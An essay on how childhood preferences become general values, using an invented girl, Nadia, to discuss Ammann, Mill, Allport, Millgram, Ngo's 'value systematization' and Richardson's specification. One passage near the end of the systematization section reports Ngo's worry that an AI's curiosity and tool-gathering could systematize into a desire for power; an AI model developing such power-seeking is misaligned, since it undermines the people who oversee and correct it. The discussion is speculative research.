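# From childhood preferences to abstract goals: value change and reflective endorsement

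## What changes when a childhood preference becomes a general value?

Value change is the process by which a person starts or stops caring about something. Philosophers study it in ethics, metaethics and decision theory, the formal study of choice. Decision theory usually takes a person's preferences as given and asks how she should act on them. One familiar kind of value change happens between childhood and adulthood. Children mostly want particular things, such as a toy or a win at a game. Adults also care about achievement, loyalty or justice, although they still pursue these through particular jobs, friends and causes. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this change and whether the child's opinion of the result should count.

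Nadia is an invented example. At seven she wants to beat her brother at draughts, to keep one stuffed rabbit, and to save the tree in her garden, which her parents plan to cut down. She has never heard of a wetland and has no views about achievement. At thirty she values achievement, loyalty, and the protection of nature. She pursues achievement by designing bridges, loyalty in two old friendships, and the protection of nature in one wetland. She has not played draughts for years, and the rabbit is in a box in her parents' attic.

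### Desires, preferences, goals and values

A desire is a state of mind with typical effects on what a person does, feels and thinks about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of someone who wants tea. She tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps thinking about it. Seven-year-old Nadia's desire for the rabbit likewise leads her to hunt for it at bedtime and makes her miserable when it is missing. Theorists dispute which of these effects makes the state a desire. On the most widely held view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Other theories give the central role to pleasure, attention, or the thing's seeming good. The choice of theory affects when a desire counts as having ended. At thirty, Nadia would make no effort to recover the rabbit but would be pleased to come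 across it, so she still has the desire on a pleasure-based theory but has more or less lost it on an action-based one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Nadia can want the rabbit without comparing it to anything, but she prefers it to the new bear only if she ranks the two. A goal is an outcome someone is trying to bring about. Saving the tree is one of Nadia's goals if she is pestering her parents about it, but only a wish if she has given up.

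A value here is something a person cares about in a lasting way, so that it shapes what she counts as a reason. Calling something her value describes her and leaves open whether the thing deserves her care. The content of a general value is something broad, such as loyalty, and its particular object is the friend or wetland in which she pursues it.

People care about some things only as a means. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates final goods, or ends, from instrumental goods, or means. She treats this as a different distinction from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic goods. Langton (2007) quotes her as saying that intrinsic goods have their value in themselves, while extrinsic goods get it from some other source. Many philosophers treat the two distinctions as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), for example,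 lists "in itself" and "for its own sake" as descriptions of the same sort of value. Nadia's rabbit is a reason to keep the distinctions apart. It may matter to her only because she has had it since she was a baby, which is a fact about its history and would not be true of an identical rabbit from the shop. She can still want it for its own sake, and not as a means to something else.

Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, proposes that valuing a thing for the sake of something else involves taking on certain reasons because one wants the thing to contribute to that further end. If Nadia looks after the rabbit only because it helps her sleep, she should lose those reasons once a night-light works better. If she keeps looking after it, she valued it for more than its help with sleep.

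### New beliefs or new values

A person's preferences can reverse while her final values stay exactly where they were. Richard Jeffrey's model of 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences sets out, shows how. Let $u$ assign a number to every complete way the world might be, according to how good the person finds it. The value she puts on a proposition $X$, written $U(X)$, is the average of $u$ over all the worlds in which $X$ is true, weighted by how probable she thinks each one. When she learns that some proposition $A$ is true, her new valuation is

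$$U_A(X) = U(A \cap X)$$

that is, she now values $X$ as she previously valued $X$ and $A$ together. The function $u$ does not move. Only the weights do.

In a variant of the story, Nadia wants the tree saved purely for the blackbirds. A standing tree with blackbirds is worth 10 to her, a standing tree without them 2, and a lawn to play on 5. She thinks it 90 per cent likely that the birds will nest, so the tree scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2, and she prefers it to the lawn. Then she learns that the birds have gone for good. The tree now scores 2, so she prefers the lawn. In this framework, a change of values is a change in $u$ itself. Nadia's values are therefore the same as before, since none of the three original numbers has changed.

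A change set off by new information can be more than a change of belief. Suppose Nadia, at nineteen, reads a book about a drained marsh and from then on cares about marshes for their own sake. The book caused the change, but perhaps nothing she already wanted, combined with the facts in the book, gave her a reason for it. To tell whether only her beliefs changed, one has to ask whether her old final values and the new facts together already supported the new preference.

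Some economists doubt that $u$ ever needs to change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in information, prices and income, can explain habits, addiction and fashion. The entry on preferences gives four arguments that preferences do change. First, many successful explanations of behaviour cite changed preferences, for instance through parental influence or social imitation. Second, behaviour changes with the body, as when appetite follows blood sugar. Third, most people remember their own preferences changing, and a child's favourite activities give way to new pleasures. Fourth, it is hard to make sense of refining one's taste or restraining oneself if one's motivation cannot change.

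Memory is weaker evidence of value change than it seems, because the dispute is about how to interpret the memory. Nadia remembers loving draughts and knows that she now loves designing bridges. A defender of fixed values can accept both facts and say that she always wanted the feeling of being good at something, and that designing bridges turned out to be a better source of it.

In *Premise one*, an essay from a series on value change, Nora Ammann (2023) responds to the argument that when someone's values seem to change, only their way of pursuing a deeper value has changed. She accepts that this is sometimes right. Someone who likes chocolates and believes a yellow box contains some will want the box until they find it empty, but their values haven't changed when they lose interest. If Garry sets out to appreciate poetry and succeeds, one could similarly say that he always valued pleasure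 and has found another way to get it. Ammann objects that someone can invent a fixed deeper value to explain any change, so being able to invent one is no evidence that the explanation is right. The deeper value also has to be so abstract that it predicts very little. We couldn't tell from "Garry seeks pleasure" whether he will like jazz. She also worries that, in practice, a friend who described poetry as an effective strategy for seeking pleasure would give Garry less reason to try it than one who could say what she finds marvellous in it.

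The deep-value story may still be true of a particular person, but these objections show that anyone who tells it needs more evidence, perhaps from something like the night-light test. If Nadia designs bridges for the feeling of competence, she should be willing to swap them for a puzzle that gives her more of that feeling with less trouble. If she would refuse because she wants the bridge to stand and to be her work, then she wants more than the feeling.

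### Replacement, development and refinement

Ammann sorts genuine value change into three kinds. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue. Her example is Anna, who ate meat, changed her values about the moral standing of animals, and became a vegetarian. In development, a person adds a value without giving one up, as Bob does when he comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. In refinement, a person arrives at a more nuanced or elaborate version of a value they already hold. Clara, for example, used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later came to think it also rules out deceiving people by other means.

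Ammann does not claim that the kinds are mutually exclusive or that they cover everything. Her first example, Anna, is a case of replacement only if we stipulate that Anna's concern itself changed. If Anna always cared about the suffering of anything that can suffer, and only later learned that pigs can, then her belief changed, as Nadia's did when the blackbirds left.

According to Ammann, a genuine value change makes a substantive difference to the person's reasoning and behaviour, and it could have gone another way. Clara might instead have refined honesty by asking whether white lies are acceptable, or whether it matters that one tells the truth gladly. Ammann excludes what she calls pretend change, as when someone acts against her values at gunpoint without acquiring new ones.

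Nadia's history doesn't fit neatly under the three headings. If she lost the wish to beat her brother and became interested in making things well instead, that is replacement. If she became loyal to her friends while she was still devoted to the rabbit, that is development. Her step from caring about one tree to caring about nature in general looks most like refinement, but Clara began with a general value and made it more exact, whereas Nadia began with a tree. Her step better fits what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls "value systematization", which means coming to treat earlier values as cases of a simpler and broader one.

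### Did she change, or find out?

Adults often describe their past as if their values had never changed. At thirty, Nadia might say, "I always cared about nature. I just didn't have the words for it." On this rival description, she discovered values she already had, much as she might discover that she had always been short-sighted.

Ammann's first argument against fixed values is that they would require children to already have all the values they will hold as adults, and children do not appear to. A child who wants to be a vet may end up wanting to be a violinist, and few seven-year-olds have any position on pacifism or marriage. The natural reply is that the adult values are latent in the child and unfold later. Ammann answers with the example of a child who hates all violence. She might become a pacifist, or she might come to defend the state's monopoly on force because it keeps the total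 amount of violence down. If her early attitude really leaves both outcomes open, then her values change whichever one she reaches. If only one was ever possible and observers can't tell which, the theory of latent values survives, but it relies on a hidden entity that doesn't help anyone predict anything.

Her second argument, which she treats as the most important, is that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they have never conceived of. Reliable contraception, for example, raised questions about sex and marriage on which earlier generations had formed no attitude. If every later value had been latent in childhood, a child would have had to represent in advance everything she would ever evaluate. Logicians have run into the same difficulty. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues note that most models of rational action define all possible states and actions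 beforehand and let preferences change only when beliefs do. Their own model also lets preferences change when unforeseen possibilities come to light.

This argument seems too quick. A general value can apply to things its holder has never thought of, just as a rule of addition applies to numbers no one has yet added. If Nadia already cared about living things as such at seven, her concern covered wetlands before she had the concept of one, and learning about them added to her knowledge of the world without changing what she valued. The question is whether she had this general concern at seven or only an attachment to the tree, and the novelty of wetlands does not settle it.

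According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, when a person has no settled ranking of two options, there may be exactly one way to fill the gap, typically because she has a complete underlying ranking that she has yet to find by reflection or observation. There may also be several ways to fill it, which leaves the outcome undetermined, and some gaps cannot be filled at all. Discovery corresponds to the first case and value change to the second.

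Ideally, one would take Nadia as she was at seven, repeatedly vary her school, friends and town, and see what she comes to value. The discovery story gains support if she comes to care about nature nearly every time, and loses support if she sometimes ends up caring about gardens, family property or winning arguments with her parents instead. Nobody can run this experiment on one person, and Ammann concedes that her phrase "could have, in the relevant sense, taken a different path" leaves a good deal unexplained. Here, the relevant sense is that the child's attitudes are held fixed while her later experience varies.

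Even a perfectly uniform result would not establish discovery. If every human being came to enjoy bitter drinks at twenty, the change would be inevitable, but it would still be a genuine change, because a seven-year-old who spits out coffee does not secretly like it. Ammann's second mark of genuine change, that it could have gone another way, would wrongly exclude this case. To show discovery, we also need some sign that the value already influenced the child, and we can look for it in the ordinary effects of desire. In Nadia's case, we would ask whether at seven she was upset about other trees, including ones she had never climbed, whether she would have accepted a sapling in exchange, and whether she noticed when someone dug up a hedge. If the answers are yes, her claim at thirty that she always cared about nature is roughly right. If she cared only about the one tree with the good branch,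 she is reading her present values back into her past. Mixed answers are likely, and then it is fair to say that she discovered part of the value and created the rest.

### Three standpoints on the same change

Whether a change occurred is one matter, and whether the person approves of it is another. Reflective endorsement means approving of one's own desire or value after stepping back to assess it. Philosophers dispute what that approval consists in, but even before they settle this, one needs to know who is doing the assessing. The verdict may come from any of three standpoints:

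- Prospective endorsement: the earlier self, as she actually is, approves of the later value.
- Hypothetical endorsement: the earlier self would approve if she were better informed or reasoned better.
- Retrospective endorsement: the later self looks back and approves of the change.

"Earlier self" and "later self" here are just names for the same person before and after.

Suppose someone tells Nadia at seven that she will grow up to be loyal to two women she has not met yet, and that her rabbit will live in a box in the attic. She is appalled, because loyalty to strangers means nothing to her and she thinks the rabbit will be lonely. Prospective endorsement fails because she rejects, at seven, what she will later value.

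One way to idealize Nadia's preferences is to use Richard Arneson's account of "ideally considered preferences", which the entry on preferences quotes. These are the preferences a person would have after thorough deliberation, calm and clear-headed, with all the pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. This better-informed Nadia knows that stuffed rabbits don't get lonely. She also knows what it is like to have a friend for twenty years, and she approves of the loyalty. But her approval is conditional, because she may still ask why the loyalty doesn't extend to the rabbit, which was there first, and want the rabbit on a shelf.

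At thirty, Nadia approves without conditions. She seldom thinks of the rabbit, but she is fond of it when she does, and she considers the attic a perfectly good place for it.

These three verdicts on the same person and toy, a refusal, a qualified yes and a plain yes, each have a weakness. The child rejects something she doesn't understand. The adult judges her values by those same values, so her approval would count for more if she could have withheld it. (Quite possibly, she would also approve if somebody had manipulated her into them; Ammann treats whether a change is legitimate as a separate issue from whether it is real.) The better-informed child's verdict is hard to establish because, according to the entry on preferences, there is no easy way to work out someone's ideally considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances.

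The last difficulty is worse if Nadia's values changed than if she discovered them. If she was loyal by nature, telling her more about herself would lead her to recognise it, and the hypothetical question would have a definite answer. But if her attachment to the rabbit could have grown into loyalty, a love of old things, or nothing much, there may be several better-informed versions of Nadia, all equally faithful to the child, who disagree about the box in the attic.

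## How do several desires become one general value?

Suppose Nadia's values really changed between the ages of seven and thirty, and she did not just find words for what she had always cared about. Two changes then need explaining. She came to want some things for their own sake that she had once wanted only for what they brought her. Her wants also became broader, so that she now cares about achievement rather than beating her brother at draughts. Either change can happen without the other. For example, a man who grew up poor and now hoards coins has come to want them for their own sake, but his wants have not become broader.

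### From means to end

John Stuart Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He accepts the obvious objection that people also want money and virtue, sometimes for no further purpose, and answers it by describing how a means becomes an end. Money, he says, starts out no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and its worth is only that of the things it will buy. But having money goes together with getting what one wants so often that, by association, people come to desire the money itself. The desire to possess it can become stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it used to serve fade. By then money is part of the person's happiness, so having it makes him happy and failing to get it makes him unhappy, whatever he would have spent it on.

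On this view, virtue starts the same way. At first, a child wants pleasure and to avoid pain, and has no desire to be honest or loyal. At eight, Nadia saves a seat on the bus for a friend because the friend shares her crisps and sulks if there is no seat. Nadia repeatedly gets company and approval when she stands by her friend, and quarrels when she lets her down. Eventually she enjoys being loyal, and it hurts her to be disloyal, even when nobody would find out.

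This helps to explain how several desires can contribute to one value. According to Mill, much of the attraction of power and fame is that they help people get almost everything else they want, so people come to associate power and fame with all of those things. Something similar could happen with skill. Suppose being good at things wins Nadia her games of draughts, her father's attention and a place in the swimming team. Skill is the means to all three, so it takes on some of the appeal of each.

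For Mill, happiness is a whole made up of parts such as music and health, and people want each part for itself rather than as a means to something further. Someone who comes to love virtue therefore has a new final value, even if Mill still calls what she wants "happiness". This differs from the story Ammann criticises, in which a fixed desire for pleasure lies behind every apparent change of values. The two may sound alike because Mill calls the new ends "parts of happiness", and he does hold that nobody can desire a thing except in proportion as the idea of it is pleasant.

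Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argues that an adult motive grows out of earlier ones but stops depending on them, much as a tree no longer lives off its seed. The remaining bond is "historical, not functional". He was arguing against the many psychologists of his time who traced adult motives back to a few shared instincts. William McDougall, for instance, derived the enthusiasm of a collector of bric-a-brac, the kindness of an old philanthropist and a mother's care from one parental instinct. Allport imagines a man who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker. He no longer needs a sailor's wages, but he longs for the sea more than ever. Similarly, a student may take a course because it is compulsory, or to please his parents, and end up absorbed in the subject for life.

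Some of the experiments he cites support this better than others. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often kept performing it when they were full, and workers who had sped up for a special incentive kept up the pace after it ended. These behaviours outlasted their original motives, but a rat or a worker can keep up a routine without caring about it. Another finding is closer to valuing, because one interest affected what people noticed and admired across many kinds of object. People with strong aesthetic interests noticed and remembered more items about art when they scanned a newspaper, took more interest in clothes, and ranked aesthetic qualities high when rating other people's virtues. However, the finding doesn't show that the interest grew out of some other need.

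McDougall objected that if a means could turn into a motive, habits should drive people harder the more they perfect them, yet hardly anyone gets dressed for the sake of dressing. Allport agreed and amended the theory so that a skill motivates people only while they are still perfecting it. Learner drivers are keen to drive, for example, while experienced ones mostly drive to get somewhere. An interest in art or science lasts because nobody ever fully masters either. This suggests one reason Nadia's interest might have moved on from draughts. Once she could beat her brother every time, she had nothing left to strive for, whereas there is always a harder bridge to design. The amendment explains the ex-sailor less well, since he isn't trying to perfect anything.

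Allport wanted to explain concrete motives, such as the banker's love of the sea, and thought psychologists relied too much on abstract ones. His theory can explain why the banker still loves the sea, but not how someone who loves one tree comes to care about nature.

### Learning what is worth wanting

In *Practical Induction* (1997), the philosopher Elijah Millgram argues that people can reach general values by reasoning, much as they reach general beliefs. He rejects instrumentalism, the view that practical reasoning only works out how to satisfy desires one already has. In practical induction, a person starts from judgments that particular things were worth doing and infers a more general judgment that covers them all. In a review of the book, Andrei Buckareff gives the example that he has drunk many pints of Guinness, each worth drinking, and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking.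 That conclusion can then guide what he orders.

Nadia might reason this way over several years. Beating her brother was worth the practice, and swimming her first length and building a den that kept the rain out were worth the effort too. Winning doesn't explain all three, because she had nobody to beat in the pool or the den. Then her brother lets her win a game, and she doesn't enjoy it at all. The idea that doing difficult things well is worthwhile fits all four experiences, and it is close to what she means by achievement at thirty.

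Millgram thinks that disappointments like this one teach people a great deal. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he calls "I want it!" a childish reason in the strictest sense. Adults learn what matters by generalizing from disappointments and pleasant surprises. Millgram, for example, went into philosophy expecting to solve problems that would stay solved, so that others could build on the solutions. Instead he found that philosophers take apart whatever their colleagues publish. By trying both, he also found that solving problems and dismantling other people's solutions were enormously rewarding, because he came to understand the problems better. So he kept doing philosophy but changed his mind about the point of it. He adds that someone with a large ambition would do well to try the parts most likely to disappoint her before pursuing the whole.

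A critic can say that this is just ordinary induction combined with an old desire. Buckareff bases this objection on Gilbert Harman's principle, which favours theoretical reasoning wherever it is enough to reach the conclusion. On this reading, Nadia predicts from past cases that she will enjoy difficult tasks, and she wanted enjoyment all along, so only her beliefs have changed. Millgram accepts that such descriptions are sometimes correct. But they require the person to already have a desire that matches whatever the induction turns up, and he argues that someone entering a completely new kind of activity has no such desire.

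Buckareff isn't certain that this answers the critic, and it does seem to have a gap. The desire for enjoyment is broad enough to match almost anything, including activities nobody has thought of yet. The dispute then returns to the earlier question of whether such an abstract desire explains anything, and a refusal to swap the bridge for a puzzle would again count against the critic.

Millgram also argues that people are entitled to reason this way. Someone who asks "What should I do?" assumes there is a single agent who can act on the answer. To be one agent, she has to bring her competing concerns into some order, and on his view only practical induction can supply the judgments that connect them. Buckareff considers this the strongest point in the theory's favour. The argument defends the method better than it defends any particular result, because Nadia could still generalize badly,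 for instance from three successes that were all easy.

### One simpler value in place of many

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo suggests that a person's earlier values can come under a new concept, a process he calls value systematization. He compares this to science, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity and Darwin's theory explained most animal behaviour in terms of traits that increase fitness. His brief human examples include many separate concerns about humans harming nature that turn into an identity as an environmentalist, a person's concern for herself and those around her that widens to a far larger circle, and a childhood desire to win games that becomes a desire for large-scale achievements.

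In the environmentalist case, Nadia might start at seven by wanting the tree in her garden saved. At ten she is angry with a farmer who has dug up a hedge, and at twelve with a factory that has let oil into a stream. These grievances are separate until she learns the concept of a habitat. Then all three start to look like cases of people destroying places where things live. She begins to care about habitats as such, including a wetland she has never visited. This new concern can also conflict with an old one. If the tree belongs to a species that crowds out the local plants, she may now think her parents should cut it down.

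Practical induction doesn't work quite like this. In an induction, the particular judgments are the evidence, so the general conclusion is only as good as they are. A systematized value can overrule the values it came from. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake and then becomes a utilitarian, a person who cares mainly about maximizing welfare. This person concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. (Values can also move the other way, from broad to specific, which Ngo calls value concretization.)

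Ngo thinks that how far someone systematizes depends on a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the pull towards keeping the values and goals they already have. Utilitarianism is his clearest example because one concern covers so many moral intuitions. But its followers must accept conclusions that most people find repugnant, so he thinks it mainly attracts those who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. In other areas, such as taste in food, people barely systematize at all, and few feel any urge to.

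### The trade-off in numbers

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. This formula is only an illustration, and Ngo doesn't propose one:

$$\text{Score} = \text{preferences preserved} - k \times \text{number of values held}$$

Here $k$ is the weight a person gives to simplicity. Suppose Nadia has ten separate desires, each of which settles one choice for her. If she keeps all ten, she would make all ten choices as before. If she replaces them with two general values, say achievement and loyalty, she would make nine of the choices as before. With achievement alone, she would make seven as before.

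| What she holds | Score | $k = 0.1$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate desires | $10 - 10k$ | 9 | 5 | −20 |
| Two general values | $9 - 2k$ | 8.8 | 8 | 3 |
| One general value | $7 - k$ | 6.9 | 6.5 | 4 |

Going from ten desires to two values loses her one preference and removes eight items, so it is worthwhile if $k$ is above 1/8. Going from two values to one loses two more preferences and removes only one item, so it is worthwhile only if $k$ is above 2. Between 1/8 and 2, she does best with two general values. With these numbers, a mild taste for simplicity is enough for a person to give up a long list of separate desires, but she would need a very strong one to end up with a single value.

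The result changes if some desires matter more than others, and one strong attachment can be enough to stop a child from systematizing. Suppose the preference she would lose by adopting two general values is the one about keeping her rabbit, and it counts for five instead of one. Ten separate desires now preserve 14, while the other two totals stay the same because both already excluded the rabbit. At $k = 0.5$, the separate desires score 9 and the two general values score 8, so she should keep the separate desires.

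It is also hard to say what counts as one value. Nadia could invent the word "loychievement" for loyalty and achievement together and claim to hold only one value. To rule this out, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on how many words she uses. Ngo says that a value is simple relative to the concepts a person already uses to understand the world, and he admits that the notion needs more work. Thane Ruthenis also pointed out, in an exchange with Ngo, that having no values is simplest of all. A person with none would score 0 on this formula, which beats a single general value once $k$ is above 7, so simplicity can't be the only consideration.

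### Layers

The arithmetic counts each old preference as either preserved or lost, but a preference might also persist unnoticed. Ngo later suggested that systematization may happen repeatedly, in layers, with the earlier layers persisting underneath and becoming harder to reach. In his example, small children fear many things without knowing why. When they learn about death, they come to understand much of that fear as a fear of dying. This seems to happen far less consciously than a conversion to utilitarianism. He pictures the mind as two overlapping upside-down pyramids. One rests on a few visceral motives, such as avoiding pain and finding love, and the other on a few principles, such as saving the planet. The reasoning part of the mind tries to systematize the motives it can observe, but it can't observe the deepest ones.

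On this picture, Nadia at thirty might hold loyalty as a principle and still panic briefly when a friend doesn't answer a message, because at four she was terrified that nobody would collect her from nursery. Ngo said he was confused about how the layers relate, and his main example, the child who learns about death, is open to doubt. One reader replied that evolution gave people separate fears of heights, snakes and suffocation, all for the same reason. If so, the child is recognising a pattern that natural selection had already put there, not creating one.

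In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo models the trade-off between simplicity and conservatism as a kind of bargaining. He treats a person's goals as small agents, each pursuing its own interests, and the wish to systematize as another party to the bargaining. In this model, conservatism arises because each existing goal resists being dropped. A goal that gained influence early can keep some of it after more sophisticated goals arrive, and Ngo says his own childhood goals still affect what he does. He calls the model speculative and vague, and it relies on the large assumption that a goal can act strategically.

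Ngo developed this idea to predict how the values of AI systems might change, and he agrees that value systematization is very speculative. He fears that an AI with mostly acceptable values, such as curiosity and gaining access to tools, could systematize them into a desire for power. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) may be the closest experiment so far. It gave nine language models a series of choices in which a user's preferred value always came with the same superficial feature, for instance avoiding harm with formal language. It then separated the two and asked what the user would choose. On average, the models' predictions followed the value only 30 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. But this measures what a model infers about someone else from examples in a prompt, not whether its own values become simpler. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026)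 is closer to Ngo's idea. It claims that larger models have denser and more consistent values because they have to compress their training data. A difference between large and small models still wouldn't show that any one model had absorbed its old values into a new one.

### Causes and reasons

An account can explain why someone's values changed without implying that she had any reason to change them. Allport, for example, uses the same principle to explain a musician's devotion and other people's phobias, tics and compulsions, so a motive can become independent whether or not it is a good one to have. Association likewise produces misers as well as honest people. Mill approves of some results and not others, but he judges them by their effects on other people rather than by how they arose. The love of virtue benefits others, while the love of money, power or fame often harms them. He says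 we have no reason to presume something intrinsically good because it results from habit.

If practical induction works, it makes the change rational, because the person has premises she can re-examine and later disappointments count against her conclusion. We can therefore tell the accounts apart in a particular life by how an interest responds to disappointment. The student who took a compulsory course was still absorbed in the subject decades later. Several barren years should weaken his interest if he learned from experience that the subject was worth his time, but not if the interest has become autonomous. A real student's interest could easily be a mixture of both.

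Resistance to disappointment isn't always a fault, though. Allport describes a woman who looks after an unwanted baby because she fears her neighbours' criticism, and who comes to love the child through caring for him. He grows up to be a criminal and drains her money and strength, but she stands by him. Few people would say that she ought to conclude from her disappointments that caring for him isn't worthwhile. If Nadia's loyalty to her friends is at all like this, then persisting despite bad experiences is part of what makes it loyalty. Practical induction therefore seems to suit achievement better than loyalty.

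Systematization is harder to classify. Ngo offers it as a mechanism, and a pressure towards simpler values could change a person's values even if they had no reason to simplify them. But he also thinks that a capable mind can notice that some of its values don't make sense and correct them, which would make the change at least partly rational. Whether the change is rational depends on how seriously we can take the comparison with science.

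### What do simplified values answer to?

Physicists can't adopt a theory just because it is simple, since observations may refute it. In Ngo's account, the values a person already has take the place of the observations, and conservatism is the requirement to fit them. But a change in values can remove the old values that don't fit. An astronomer who stops believing a measurement that conflicts with a theory will face the same conflict at the next measurement, whereas if Nadia stops caring about the rabbit, her new values no longer conflict with anything she cares about. One commenter on Ngo's post suspects that people carry over a taste for simplicity from beliefs, where it works very well, to values, where it may not.

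Facts can rule out some values. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is for his soul to reach heaven. If he becomes convinced that there are no souls and no heaven, he must drop the goal or find a reasonable substitute, such as avoiding torture while alive. Most childhood desires, including Nadia's wish to keep the rabbit, don't depend on such a mistake.

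Millgram's disappointments look more like data, because they arrive whether or not anyone wants them. When her brother let her win, Nadia expected to be pleased and wasn't. But this evidence still depends partly on her values, because she was disappointed only because she already cared, without realising it, about earning the win. A child who just liked winning would have been delighted. Experience can correct what a person thinks she values, or reveal a concern she hadn't put into words. It is less clear that it could show her to be wrong about something she values wholeheartedly and still enjoys.

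Ngo instead replies that unsystematized values leave conflicts undecided. Someone who holds two moral rules and no procedure for ranking them has no well-defined answer when they clash. He mentions the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Many people say that it is right to pull a lever to divert the trolley but wrong to push a man onto the track to stop it, yet they also say that it makes no moral difference whether one uses a lever or one's hands. A more systematic value would settle such cases, as well as questions like what counts as lying. Ngo compares this to Darwin's effect on biology. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea that organisms suited their surroundings, and afterwards they could see that this idea had never been precise enough to make sense. Keeping one's old values therefore has a drawback too, because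 they give no answer in many situations.

This gives people a reason to want more definite values, but definite values needn't be simple. Another commenter points out that someone can settle a clash by adding an exception, such as "in this situation, rule X wins over rule Y", and that this resembles how people acquire expertise. As chess players improve, their rules become more fine-grained and full of exceptions. A person could also follow whichever value feels stronger at the time. She would always reach a decision, although she might decide differently on another day.

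The need for an answer also doesn't determine which answer to adopt. Suppose a friend of Nadia's needs help on the weekend before a bridge design is due. A rule that puts achievement first would settle the matter, and so would a rule that puts loyalty first. The two rules are equally simple, and may preserve equally many of her childhood preferences. Ngo doesn't claim to know how to choose between them. He thinks people should neither systematize their values completely nor preserve them completely, and says that finding the right amount of systematizing, if there is one, will take a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

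## What happens to the particular things once loved?

Nadia can't tell from her loyalty alone whether to help her friend this weekend or finish the bridge design. She has to decide what loyalty requires in this case. People have to make this kind of decision before they can act on any general value, so someone who has moved from particular attachments to general values has to return to particular things, though not necessarily the ones she started with. At thirty, with the rabbit in the attic, Nadia looks after a wetland she had never heard of at seven.

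### Making a general value definite

In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on Aramis, a transport system meant to take each passenger straight to her destination with no changes or stops. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, imagines a tired commuter who hears the description and says that someone should build it. Millgram thinks the right answer is "build what?" Nobody can order a part for Aramis until somebody has designed the system, and designing it means fully deciding what they want. Philosophers use the term specification for making a general end more definite by deciding what would count as achieving it in a particular situation.

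Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends, and specification looks like an exception. Aurel Kolnai went further in his paper *Deliberation is of Ends*. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* cites him for the view that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends. This view has some merit, though it sounds extreme. Nadia can use a map to find the quickest route to her friend's flat. She only has to deliberate if that route goes past her mother's house and she would feel bad about not stopping, because then she is weighing one thing she cares about against another.

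Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, argues that Aristotle allowed for this, because his phrase "toward the end" covers two relations. Something can be a means to an end, as a cloak is to covering the body or a drug is to relieving pain. It can also be a constituent of an end, so that its existence itself counts as achieving the end, wholly or in part. When Nadia sits with her friend in hospital, the visit is part of being loyal, not a way to produce loyalty later. On Wiggins's reading, working out what the end consists in is an intellectual problem, and people can get it wrong.

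Henry Richardson gave specification its name and its most exact definition. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents it as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to looking for means. He points out that the ends people start with needn't be absolute. Someone who wants to stand by her friends doesn't usually mean every friend on every occasion. To compare a broad end with a narrower one, he considers an absolute version of each, with no exceptions. The narrower end specifies the broader one if it meets three conditions:

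- Whatever satisfies the absolute version of the narrower end also satisfies the absolute version of the broader one.
- The narrower end adds substance, for instance by saying when, how, by whom or to whom. Rearranging the wording or tacking on an exception isn't enough.
- The additions are relevant to the broader end.

"Stand by my friends by going to them in an emergency" specifies "stand by my friends". "Do favours for people who may return them" fails the first condition, because Nadia could do that without having any friends. "Stand by my friends except when a bridge is due" only adds an exception, and "Stand by my friends while wearing green" adds something irrelevant.

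These conditions don't rule out much. "Stand by my friends by sending them kind messages" seems to pass, and it would leave Nadia's weekends free. Richardson therefore needs a way to tell good specifications from arbitrary ones. He had proposed one in his Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), where he develops Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom. A person should specify an end so that it gives the best fit among all her ends, and trained perception helps her notice which of them are at stake in a situation. Kind messages fit well with Nadia's work but badly with her wish for close friends, because people who only send messages don't stay close for long. Going whenever anyone asks fits well with that wish but badly with her work. If she goes at once in an emergency and otherwise keeps one evening a week free, whatever work is due, she serves both ends reasonably well.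 Her decision this weekend would then depend on whether her friend has had an accident or wants help moving a sofa.

The test of fit also helps explain why people don't simply return to what they loved as children. The test is whether a specification of loyalty fits the ends Nadia has now. "Keep faith with whatever kept me company" would be a good specification, and it would cover the rabbit. But if she no longer cares about the rabbit, the test gives her no reason to choose a version of loyalty that includes it.

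### Can fit tell a good specification from a bad one?

Millgram, who defends learning from experience as a way of reaching general values, has doubts about this kind of standard. The test of fit resembles reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about cases until they agree. *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that, for the foreseeable future, this method is available only locally and can't be relied on to drive change across the whole of philosophy, still less elsewhere. Millgram had also raised a computational problem in a 2000 article on coherence. If Nadia has 20 ends and can specify each in two ways, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. She can't compare them all, and the best combination she finds may be very different from the best possible one.

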